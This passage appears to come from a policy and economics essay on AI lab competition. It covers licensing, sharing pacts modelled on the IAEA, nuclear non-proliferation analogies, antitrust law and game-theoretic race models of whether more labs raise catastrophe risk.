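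Gallini's result assumes that a firm's current technology has no effect on its ability to invent the next one. Choi (1997) questioned this assumption in *A Dynamic Analysis of Licensing*. A rival can learn from a licence how to overtake the firm that granted it, which Choi calls the "boomerang" effect. If the licence in the example raised the rival's chance of success from 50% to 70%, the rival would want a share of at least 5.1 to give up research. That would leave the incumbent 4.9, so it would do better to offer no licence and risk the rival's research succeeding.

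Firms often respond by licensing only their older technology. Choi argues that the danger of being overtaken does not fully explain this, because the licensee could compensate the licensor for it in advance. But much technical knowledge is informal, so a court cannot tell whether the licensor handed over its best methods, and a licensor that has already been paid may hold them back. An AI lab that promised a potential founder its best training methods would have the same problem, since many of those methods exist only in its researchers' heads. Some licences protect the licensor with a grant-back clause, which requires the licensee to share its improvements. Choi cites a survey that found such clauses in 43% of licensing agreements.

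An incumbent can also license its technology to one firm to keep out another. *Horizontal Licensing* (Hasson, 2004), an undergraduate thesis at Duke University, models two existing firms threatened by a third. In one example, the price of a product is 12 minus the total quantity sold, and a firm with the best technology can make it at no cost per unit. If the two firms merge, a newcomer with equally good technology would earn 16 before its set-up cost. If the better firm licenses its technology to the other and both keep competing, the newcomer would earn 9. A newcomer with a set-up cost of 12 would therefore enter against the merged firm but not against the two licensed ones. The existing firms would earn 16 in total after a merger and 32 after a licence. By this logic, merging OpenAI with Anthropic, as OpenAI's board proposed in 2023, might have made the market more attractive to a third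 lab.

### A pact that holds only at some distances

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a bargain between states in which a country behind in AI forgoes the most powerful kind and the leader shares other discoveries with it. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully and checks that they are not building bombs.

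In the model, each country decides in every period whether to pay for research, which may produce a discovery. Ordinary discoveries bring steady benefits, and a country earns more from those its rival lacks. Any discovery might be "transformative AI", which ends the race and brings the winner a benefit and the loser a loss in every later period. Research can cause accidents that hurt both countries.

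Under the pact, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it shares one older discovery with the other country, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the other country starts research, the race resumes permanently. The pact has to rely on this threat because no court can order a powerful state to keep its word. The pact works only if both countries prefer it to the race at every stage.

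Stafford and Trager work through a case in which research has a 40% chance of producing a discovery in each period and each discovery has a 10% chance of being transformative. The sharing pact would then last 25 periods on average. It holds if the follower is exactly two discoveries behind. A follower only one discovery behind would rather race because its chance of winning is good enough. If the gap is three or more, the leader is so likely to win that it would rather race than share. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

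Lower stakes can make this pact harder to reach. When the penalty for losing fell from 4 to 1, the follower was willing to stay out whatever the gap, but the leader no longer feared a race enough to share anything. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a large gap is enough to prevent a race, because a distant follower gives up even if the leader shares nothing. If the follower's accidents would be very harmful, the leader may go on sharing however far ahead it is.

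Cash is sometimes a poor substitute for technology. After a single large payment, the follower could simply resume the race. With regular payments, the follower would stay where it is while the leader advanced, until the follower was too far behind to race and the leader could stop paying. The follower foresees this and plans to race just before that point. The leader therefore plans to stop paying earlier still, and the deal unravels from the end, like the chain store's threats. This happens when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is far off. Sharing technology avoids the problem by keeping the follower close enough to resume the race. In other cases, cash works and sharing technology does not.

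The pact can survive some opportunities to cheat. Stafford and Trager model a follower that can do research in secret and find that it may still prefer not to, for instance if transformative AI is a long way off or accidents are likely to expose the research. In another version, the follower cannot see what the leader has discovered, so the leader shares one discovery on a fixed schedule. This pact can also hold, but an honest leader may run out of discoveries to share after a long run of bad luck, and the follower will take this for a breach.

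The model suggests that most potential rivals to an AI incumbent are either too far behind or too close for sharing technology to be worthwhile to both sides. Someone without a lab is usually so far behind that the incumbent has little reason to share anything. A team of senior researchers who have just resigned already knows most of what the incumbent knows. Amodei's group, for example, had built GPT-3, so it had little to gain from being given OpenAI's older discoveries.

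The follower in this pact also accepts that the leader will reach transformative AI first and need not share it. Once the leader has it, the follower can no longer enforce the pact by threatening to resume the race. The pact can therefore prevent a careless race, but it does not reassure someone who fears what the leader will do after winning.

### What an AI lab could share

| What the incumbent shares | Fears it could ease | How it could help the partner enter |
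| --- | --- | --- |
| A board seat with a veto | Carelessness and seizure of power, while the veto lasts | The partner learns the lab's plans |
| Access to models | Carelessness, if the partner may test them | The partner can train a rival model on their output |
| A joint project | Carelessness caused by racing; seizure of power, if control is divided | The partner learns almost everything |
| Profits | Seizure of economic power | The partner gets money |

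None of these arrangements does much to reassure people who fear that a government will overrule the lab, because a partner with a veto cannot stop an export ban or a military order. A project shared between several countries might reassure them if no single government could control all of its computers.

A board seat has the unusual advantage that its holder would lose it by founding a rival, because American law generally forbids one person to sit on the boards of two competing corporations. But by then the holder will have seen the incumbent's plans, as Musk and Hoffman saw DeepMind's in 2015. A veto over specific decisions, such as releasing a model that failed a safety test, can require sharing less information than a board seat does. A veto may still fail when it matters most, as the OpenAI board's power to dismiss Altman did.

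An incumbent gives up less by offering access to its models, and can withdraw that access more easily. Stafford and Trager mention that a leader could let the follower use its technology through an online service without explaining how it works. This reduces the boomerang effect but does not remove it, since xAI partly trained Grok on the output of OpenAI's models. Access also gives a potential rival little evidence of how the incumbent will behave once it has AGI. It mostly suits potential entrants who want good AI for a business, and they may not be worried about the incumbent in the first place.

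Microsoft and OpenAI tried something close to Gallini's licence. Microsoft received rights to use OpenAI's technology but could not pursue AGI on its own until the companies revised their agreement in October 2025. A month later, Microsoft announced a team to work on superintelligence. It already had the money and computers to compete, so the restriction may have delayed a rival by several years. In exchange, OpenAI gave Microsoft a large share of its future revenue and close knowledge of its technology.

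A joint project with divided control would address more fears than any other arrangement. It would end the race between its members, and none of them could use AGI without the others. But it would also bring the technological gap between them close to zero, and Stafford and Trager's pact breaks down when the gap is that small. If the partners quarreled, each could leave with nearly everything it needed to start its own project. OpenAI began as a joint project, and former members founded three of its later rivals.

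Profit-sharing is the simplest offer to state in a contract. Under the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, an AI company would bind itself in advance to give away part of any enormous profits for the benefit of humanity. The amount would depend on the company's profits as a share of world output. Suppose world output is $120 trillion and a company promises 20% of any profits above 1% of that, or $1.2 trillion. A company with profits of $3 trillion would owe $360 billion. If it has a 1% chance of ever earning that much, the promise's expected cost at signing is only $3.6 billion.

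Signing costs little at first, so companies are easier to persuade, but their signatures are also weak evidence of good intentions. An opportunist that expects to become too powerful for courts to enforce the agreement would sign as readily as an honest company. OpenAI removed its similar cap on investors' profits long before the cap could have cost those investors a windfall.

Also unlike a licence, the Windfall Clause would send money to the public, so a potential founder would benefit from it just as much after founding a rival. It could deter entry only by reassuring people who fear that one company will own most of the economy. It offers nothing to people who fear accidents, and someone who fears a dictatorship would not expect the dictator to honour it. A potential founder would lose a personal payment by starting a rival, but if the money arrived early, it could fund the new lab.

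Paying individual founders is also difficult because there are many of them. In the licensing example, a rival wanted 4 out of a market worth 10, so the incumbent could not satisfy three such rivals. Each would demand somewhat less if the others were also doing research, but a generous deal with one would encourage more people to threaten to found a lab. Shared control has less of this problem, because a veto held by one trusted outsider may reassure all the others.

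### Nuclear guarantees

States have long experience of persuading one another not to acquire a dangerous technology. In the early 1960s President Kennedy warned that the number of countries with nuclear weapons could rise sharply within a decade. Stafford and Trager note that about 40 countries can build them but only nine have. Dalton (2026) calls efforts to limit their spread "remarkably effective", pointing to Italy and Sweden, which considered acquiring nuclear weapons but gave up the idea.

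Part of the explanation may be a trade like the one Stafford and Trager model. In 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a draft treaty that only banned the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons objected to being permanently divided from those with them, and several of the countries that objected could have built a bomb within a decade. The final Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 promised them help with peaceful nuclear technology in return for inspections. The historian Dane Swango disputes that this was a bargain, because the United States did not commit to helping every country that signed and was willing to help some that didn't sign. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise was still essential to winning over the countries that gave up weapons.

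The same trade could give a country the means to build nuclear weapons. Gartzke and Kroenig (2014), in *Nuclear Posture, Nonproliferation Policy, and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, summarise a statistical study of the IAEA's technical assistance by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow. Brown and Kaplow found that countries that received help with the nuclear fuel cycle, the processes that produce and handle reactor fuel, were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. Some may have asked for this help because they already wanted a bomb. An AI lab could try to avoid a similar risk by sharing finished applications and safety tests but not its methods for training large models.

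Guarantees of protection are another inducement. A country that feels protected by a nuclear-armed ally has less need for its own bomb. In *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, Bleek and Lorber (2013) used better data than earlier studies, which had disagreed, and found that countries with such guarantees were less likely to explore, pursue or acquire nuclear weapons than countries without them. They reached the same conclusion when they examined South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. But nuclear powers choose whom to protect, and countries choose whether to accept, so the statistical link may partly reflect which countries wanted a guarantee.

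The kind of guarantee seems to matter. In *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation*, Reiter (2014) found strong evidence that stationing foreign nuclear weapons on a country's soil reduced its motive to build its own, very limited evidence that alliances did, and none that foreign troops did. Narang's *When Nuclear Umbrellas Work* found that protected countries were less likely to seek their own weapons when their alliances had precise terms and closer military integration. Both results suggest that a vague promise of protection reassures a country less than an arrangement it can inspect. Reiter adds that a country may refuse foreign nuclear weapons for fear that they will draw it into another country's war. A potential founder who accepted a seat on an AI lab's board would similarly share the blame if the lab did something terrible.

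### West Germany

Even a strong guarantee may not reassure a potential rival. During the Cold War, West Germany had hundreds of thousands of American troops on its soil, a defense treaty, and access to American nuclear weapons. Its leaders were still interested in a bomb of their own, because they could not be sure that a future American president would defend them.

Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, studied West Germany's nuclear ambitions from 1954 to 1969 and concluded that the United States overcame them by assuring West Germany of continued protection if it gave up the bomb and threatening to withdraw that protection otherwise. Gerzhoy argues that this works only on a country that depends heavily on its protector. Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, found the argument convincing and noted Gerzhoy's count that 12 of 27 countries under American protection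 explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War. That count is compatible with Bleek and Lorber's result, since a security guarantee can make a nuclear programme less likely without making it rare.

Miller thought it was unclear how much assurance was needed. The United States had proposed a Multilateral Force, a nuclear fleet that NATO allies would control together. When President Johnson's administration abandoned the idea, West Germany began to consider its own weapons again. Shared control may have reassured West German leaders in a way that troops and promises did not. Miller also asked why a country would start a weapons programme if it could foresee the pressure that would follow, and suggested that the United States did not yet have a reputation for punishing such programmes.

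An AI incumbent has much less power to threaten a departing researcher than the United States had to threaten West Germany. The researcher depends on the incumbent for a salary and perhaps some unvested shares, and a new lab's investors can replace both. Threats would also deepen the researcher's distrust, whereas West Germany's leaders already feared the Soviet Union far more than they feared the United States.

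Assurances also have to be maintained. Dalton reports that some officials and analysts in Washington, Seoul, Tokyo and Warsaw are again discussing whether American allies should have their own nuclear weapons. A guarantee that has held for decades can stop being reassuring when people start to doubt that the next government will honor it, which is the type shift problem on a larger scale.

### The Baruch Plan

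In 1946 the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, offered to give them up. A committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal first proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and run all dangerous nuclear work. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that if one country seized the plants on its territory, others would have plants of their own. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the scheme relied on transparency and cooperation instead of immediate punishment.

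Bernard Baruch, who presented the American proposal to the United Nations that June, added swift penalties for violators and insisted that no country could veto them. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages, after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. Talks dragged on until after the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949.

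Because the two governments distrusted each other, the order of the steps probably prevented a deal. Under the American order, the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and stop its own programme while the United States still had bombs. If the United States then broke its promise, the Soviet Union would have lost years. Under the Soviet order, the United States would have given up its only advantage before it could check what the Soviet Union was doing. Even after a completed handover, American scientists would still have known how to build a bomb. The Soviet Union was also only three years from its own bomb, which by Stafford and Trager's reasoning may have been too close for it to accept any deal the Americans would offer.

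Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied the years 1944 to 1951 for lessons about other technologies. They found that radical plans for international control can win broad support when a technology threatens humanity's existence, but that the support can be tenuous and cynical. A government may back a plan because it expects the other side to reject it and take the blame. An AI incumbent could likewise offer shared control on terms it knew its critics would refuse, so the offer alone is little evidence of good faith. The terms matter more, especially what the incumbent gives up before it receives anything.

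### How companies differ from states

A country that accepts an ally's security guarantee fears a third party, so the ally's strength makes the guarantee more valuable. But the founder of a rival AI lab usually fears the incumbent itself, so the incumbent's strength makes its offers less reassuring. The failed Baruch Plan is a closer comparison, because the Soviet Union feared the United States, which made the offer.

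The number of countries is also small and fairly stable, so diplomats know whom they have to persuade. An AI incumbent can reach an agreement with every potential founder it knows about and still face one it has never heard of. Founding an AI lab may also make people rich, whereas nuclear weapons earn no revenue. And much of what a new lab needs is its founders' knowledge, which is harder to inspect than uranium or plutonium.

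*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* argues that, even between states, a regime like the Non-Proliferation Treaty may be less effective for AI than for nuclear weapons. It finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The treaty let the five existing nuclear powers keep their weapons, and it mostly restrained countries that had a powerful ally or no urgent need for a bomb. People who start AI labs out of distrust more closely resemble Israel, India and Pakistan, which thought they could rely on nobody else.

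### What competition law allows

Antitrust law limits companies' freedom to promise one another to stay out of a market, whereas states may lawfully agree not to build a weapon. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, explains that courts treat some agreements, such as fixing prices or dividing a market, as illegal whatever their purpose. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. European law also prohibits agreements that restrict competition, with exceptions for some that bring wider benefits.

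A lab takes the least legal risk when it restrains itself alone, because breaking the law requires an agreement between at least two parties. For example, it can slow down, publish its safety methods or grant licences to anyone who asks. Felstead points out that OpenAI's old promise to step aside for a safer project was riskier because it included assistance, which the other lab would have to accept.

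Paying a potential rival to stay out is far more dangerous, even if the payment takes the form of a licence. In *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia* (1990), the US Supreme Court considered an agreement between two companies that offered bar exam courses. One licensed its materials to the other for use in Georgia in return for a share of the revenue. It promised not to compete in Georgia, and the other promised not to compete elsewhere. The price of the Georgia course rose from $150 to more than $400, and the Court held the agreement unlawful on its face.

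A court might well take the same view of the cheaper licence in the example above, because that licence ended if the rival began its own research. Without that condition, the incumbent has to offer a share of 4 instead of just over 2. The law therefore makes Gallini's strategy more expensive, sometimes too expensive to be worthwhile. There is good reason for this, since customers usually benefit from the competitor that a licence would prevent, and the law has no simple way to count a lower risk of an AI disaster in the incumbent's favour.

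California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, also gives individual founders some protection by refusing to enforce most contracts that forbid former employees to compete. An exception lets someone who sells a business promise not to compete with it, so an incumbent could buy a small new lab and keep its founders out of the market for a time. An incumbent can also give its staff shares that they lose if they leave. This is allowed because the shares depend on staying in the job, not on a promise to avoid a particular market. Such shares are probably the most common way AI companies already pay potential rivals not to enter.

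Cooperation on safety falls between these cases. Felstead thinks the most useful form could be a coordinated pause, in which labs stop developing a type of model after one of them finds a dangerous capability. But a court could easily see a pause as a limit on output, which the Supreme Court has called one of the "paradigmatic examples of restraints of trade". Exchanging test methods or reports of accidents is much easier to defend. Even so, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only public ones, and Felstead suggests they may have done so because they feared regulators.

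Antitrust rules have become less clear in recent years. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which had described some kinds of cooperation that were unlikely to cause legal trouble. A law on joint research guarantees that such research is judged under the more lenient rule of reason and limits damages, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead proposes that Congress extend the law to pauses that respond to a specific danger, last for a limited time and are open to review. Congress could also copy a 2015 law that exempts companies from antitrust rules when they share information about cyber threats.

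A lab and a potential founder who wanted to pool their work could ask the Justice Department for a business review without waiting for Congress to act. In a business review, the department comments on a specific plan before anyone carries it out. It would be more likely to respond favorably to a project that still released products and admitted new members than to one whose main purpose was to prevent a new lab from being founded.

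## Whether fewer developers would be safer

Antitrust law is based on the assumption that customers usually gain when a company faces another competitor. But another AI lab may harm other people if competition pushes labs to rush and take risks. In that case, a careful incumbent would make everyone safer by talking someone out of founding a lab. Several economic models give different answers about how much harm one more lab does.

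### How rivals make each other less careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill and chooses how careful to be, from 0 to 1. A team's score is its skill minus its care, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's care is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

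A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. At an enmity of 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose skill varies between 0 and *μ*, and no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. If a team cuts its care *s* by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*, and beating a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cut makes a disaster more likely only if the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in *n* among *n* teams. Balancing the two gives

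*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

or full care if this comes to more than 1. With *μ* = 1, the chance of disaster is:

| Teams | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |

Reassurance can help in two ways in this model. If it persuades a third team not to start, the risk at full enmity falls from 67% to 50%. If the third team starts anyway, but all three come to trust each other enough to halve their enmity, the risk falls to 33%. Trust between labs can therefore matter more than the number of labs.

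Armstrong and colleagues also found that more teams can occasionally be safer, when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters much more than speed gained by cutting corners. At *μ* = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams cut corners in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

### Why two labs may be the most dangerous number

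Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, found that a third competitor can reduce the danger. Each developer chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Loosening the restrictions makes the technology more competitive, but loosening them beyond some unknown point causes a catastrophe for everyone. The least restricted technology determines the risk, even if its developer loses the contest. A developer that is stricter than the others therefore gives up competitiveness without making anyone safer, so they all end up equally strict.

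In one of Polborn's examples, avoiding a catastrophe is worth ten times as much as winning, and a small technical advantage is usually decisive. By Polborn's formula, the chance of catastrophe is 42% with two developers, 39% with three and 32% with five. The chance falls because a developer that loosens its restrictions risks the full harm of a catastrophe however many rivals it has, but a small advantage is less likely to win against many rivals. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, a team's carelessness does harm only if that team wins. Polborn's assumption that a losing developer can also do harm seems more realistic when several labs are a few months apart, because the lab in third place could also build something catastrophic.

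But Polborn's result is only a weak argument for founding a new lab. The risk depends on whichever developer is keenest to win, so a third developer twice as keen as the other two would raise the risk from 42% to 56%. A third developer that cared more about safety would not make the others stricter, and would loosen its own restrictions to match theirs. There is also always an equilibrium in which every developer is completely reckless, and the falling percentages describe only the best equilibrium.

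### Dividing the same resources among more labs

Polborn and two University of Chicago economists later reached a less favourable result about competition. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry spends a larger share on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In a summary by the university's policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explained that a disaster would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win. Altman made a similar argument for OpenAI in 2015, and each founder who accepts it gives the next one a stronger reason to do the same.

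The assumption that total resources are fixed fits a new lab that hires an incumbent's researchers and rents scarce chips, but not one that brings in new money and data centres. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but can make it either safer or more dangerous. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources are most likely to improve safety when there are few firms, because each then has enough to invest in both speed and safety.

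The study also found that if one firm can credibly commit to going more slowly, its competitors should slow down too. A government project that put safety first could have a similar effect on private labs. A careful private founder might hope to do the same, but would first have to convince the incumbents that the new lab would go slowly.

### When rivals can hold back

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, each firm can see the other's progress and change its own speed at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's AI advances beyond that knowledge. A disaster would end both firms' profits.

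Suppose two equally advanced firms discount future profits at 15% a year. Their profits grow by 10% a year if both race and by 5% if both go only as fast as safety knowledge allows. The slower pace is worth 1 / (0.15 − 0.05), or 10 times their current annual profit. If racing carries a 3% risk of disaster each year, it is worth 1 / (0.15 − 0.10 + 0.03), or 12.5 times their current annual profit. At an 8% risk, it is worth 7.7 times. The two choices are worth the same at a 5% risk.

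Fudenberg and Koh found that firms race when the danger is low and can sustain a slower pace when it is high. When it is moderate, either behaviour can persist, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Two labs could therefore slow down without an agreement, but only if both took the danger seriously.

In this model, even when firms pace themselves, a firm that is behind races until it catches up. A new lab starts behind, so it would race from the start. This adds no danger at first, because the risk depends only on the leader. Once the new lab catches up, though, the incumbents have to rely on its restraint as well.

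Hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. Suppose a lab can keep each new model secret for six months. If it races at full speed while its rival goes at half speed, it gains the equivalent of three months' full-speed progress before the rival can react. Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite, that teams take more risks when they can see how closely matched they are. But the teams in their analysis choose only once, whereas real labs can respond to each other, so outside checks on labs' internal models should usually make restraint easier.

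In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh found an exception. When firms trust each other only moderately, somewhat faster detection can make an early stop less likely, because each firm prefers to wait until it confirms that the other has stopped.

*Racing to Ruin* also finds that if rational firms can see each other stop immediately, none will continue past the point where it would stop if its rivals' progress were frozen. Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument extends to more than two firms. Suppose labs divide a fixed prize, and a year of extra progress increases a lab's weight in the division by about 12%. That year raises profits by about 6% for one of two equally advanced labs and 8% for one of three, so two labs would stop by the time the risk of disaster reached 6% a year, and three by the time it reached 8%. With nine labs the limit is 10.7%, and a tenth raises it to only 10.8%.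 A new lab therefore does much less harm in a crowded race than in a race between two incumbents.

### How much of the hurry comes from wanting to win

In the model of the White House Accord described earlier, Gan estimated a 75% chance of catastrophe if three labs raced and 6% if they followed a common rule. To explain why labs hurry, Gan calculated how much a month's delay would have to reduce the total danger before a lab accepted it. A racing lab would require a reduction of 8.3 points. Of that, about 0.25 points come from preferring earlier profits to later ones, 0.5 from ignoring the danger to other labs, and 7.5 from the prize for finishing early. Labs acting together would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.25 points.

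The prize and each lab's neglect of the danger to others reinforce each other. Without the prize, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%. If labs still competed for the prize but each counted all the danger its own research caused the others, the chance would fall only to 33%. A race among fairly conscientious labs could therefore still be dangerous. The prize matters less if the technology is safer to begin with. When Gan started from a 25% chance of catastrophe, the prize explained an average of 44% of the difference between racing and cooperating across two methods of calculation, compared with 65% in the main scenario.

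With two labs instead of three, the race takes 28 months and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With four, it takes under 15 months and the chance is 81%. More labs increase the danger whether each new lab adds its own computers to the industry's total, as Gan assumes, or the total is fixed, as in the Chicago study.

The two models differ on whether rivals copy restraint. In Gan's model, if one of two labs slows down slightly, the other does too. With three labs, the others slow down only if the prize for winning is more than three times what a lab keeps if it loses. With four labs, the prize must be more than eight times that amount, and with five, more than fifteen times, or the others speed up. Each new lab therefore makes the others less likely to match a careful lab's restraint.

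*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines what one lab could achieve by itself. The lab promises to keep the monthly risk from its models below about 1%, and to reach each level of capability no more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. Without new safety research, its final model would carry 57 times the permitted risk, so the lab has to halve the risk almost six times. At the rate of progress Gan assumes, this takes 17 months even if the lab spends all its computing on safety. The lab has 30 months in total, so it can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes.

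The lab can do most of its safety research first and then develop its models on the original schedule, shifted back by 12 months. By then it has four times as many computers, so development takes up a smaller share of them. Even if safety research is only just productive enough for this plan to work, the chance of catastrophe from the lab's own models falls from 75% to 8%. But the plan depends on the lab being able to wait a year. If a new competitor cut the longest delay the lab could accept to three months, by the same arithmetic safety research would have to be 82% as productive as assumed.

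Preventing new labs from forming in one country would also leave foreign rivals free to race. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) treats a foreign follower as a separate source of catastrophe that also learns from the leader's discoveries. These models show which assumptions matter, but their percentages come from invented scenarios and are not forecasts.

### Falling behind in the laboratory

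In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a race in pairs. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more that round. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points. The winner could then lose everything, with a probability of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version, multiplied by the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe.

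The payoffs, which Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, set out in full, imply these average scores for players who make the same choice throughout:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

In the two riskier versions, a player does best by making the same choice as the other.

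Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would influence their choices. The data supported neither prediction. They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 participants. The odds that a participant chose Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if their opponent had just done so. After a round in which both had chosen Safe, the odds were about a quarter lower for each step the participant was ahead.

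The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect of a lead was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and not significant when the researchers left players' first choices out of the analysis. It also disappeared for players who had just chosen Unsafe. The response to opponents was much clearer, but the table suggests this was simply because copying an Unsafe opponent was usually the better choice.

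A game like this can show that competition changes how people behave when nothing else differs, which is almost impossible to observe among real labs, but not how strongly a company would react. In this game a setback hurt only the winner, whereas the main worry about AI is that a setback would hurt others too. The game also always had two players, so it did not test the effect of adding a third. Pham and colleagues tried the game on AI models in groups of three to five and found no consistent effect of group size. Some of the models could recite the rules but not keep track of the race, so their choices are weak evidence of how people would act.

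### The case for a careful newcomer

Most race models make a lone developer look safe because they include accidents but leave out what the winner does with its power. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a lone lab has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophic accident and, if it avoids one, a 20% chance of seizing power. The total risk is 28%. If a second lab raised the chance of an accident to 25% but cut the chance of a seizure to 8%, the total would rise to 31%. But if the first lab's chance of seizing power were 30%, and the second lab cut the chance of a seizure to 12% with the same increase in accident risk, the total would fall from 37% to 34%. Founding a rival can therefore make sense for someone who strongly distrusts the leader's intentions, even if it makes accidents more likely.

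A lone developer could also make mistakes that nobody else could notice. It would have no other developer to test its models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done for each other. A second lab also gives researchers somewhere else to work, as Anthropic did for Jan Leike when he left OpenAI.

A careful newcomer might also raise standards. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. This fits Amodei's "Race to the Top", but the British government had also asked leading labs to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Founding a lab was not the only way to promote such policies, since the evaluators who later became METR had helped develop the idea without training a frontier model.

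Leading a frontier lab brings political influence. For example, Amodei signed the White House Accord alongside the president. But refusing the Pentagon's terms did not stop the uses he objected to, because rivals accepted those terms.

### What each new lab has added

Critics reply that every lab founded for safety has also sped up the race. They can point to a rumour about Anthropic's chatbot that reportedly hurried OpenAI into releasing ChatGPT. Anthropic has since become one of the largest buyers of computing power. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic made computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of those agreements run for years, making it harder for the company to slow down later.

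Not all of that spending is extra, because other labs would have bought some of the same chips. Even so, the money and talent that Anthropic attracted probably brought powerful AI closer. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before also suggests that the company is now speeding up progress, not merely keeping up.

The benefits of a careful newcomer seem clearest where care requires little sacrifice. Publishing a safety framework takes a lab little effort, and competitors quickly did the same. A lab that pauses while others continue could lose the lead, which is why Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause. Experience so far suggests that a newcomer's example can spread good habits but cannot slow the race much.

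A newcomer also has to be close to the frontier to have much influence, but that is where it puts the most pressure on the leader to hurry. Askell and colleagues noted that the further ahead a leading company is, the less reason it has to trade safety for speed. A small lab far behind does little harm, but few researchers, customers or officials have a reason to listen to it. Anthropic gained its influence by catching up with OpenAI, which reduced the lead that might have let OpenAI slow down.

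The evidence therefore favours fewer labs if the main danger is an accident and the remaining labs are reasonably careful. The evidence is much less clear if the leading lab might abuse its power, because nobody has yet had the opportunity to seize power with AGI, so there is no record of whether a rival would prevent it.

### An incumbent's plea

An incumbent could use these arguments to ask potential founders to stay out, but it would also have reason to do so if it cared only about winning. If a third lab joined a contest between two equally advanced labs and was as advanced as they were, each incumbent's chance of winning would fall from one-half to one-third. Keeping the third lab out is worth a sixth of the prize to each incumbent, whatever its motives.

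Calls for regulation are ambiguous in the same way. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may support common rules because the rules relieve the pressure to keep up with rivals. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect incumbents. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He said, "I think so," and Amodei agreed. Both may have meant it, but an executive who only wanted to seem responsible could have given the same answer, since nobody expected every competitor to pause.

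A founder's claim that a new lab will be safer is no easier to check, because someone who mainly wants the prize would make the same claim. In 2015, the danger of a race was an equally good argument for a single project under Hassabis whether or not Musk was right to distrust him.
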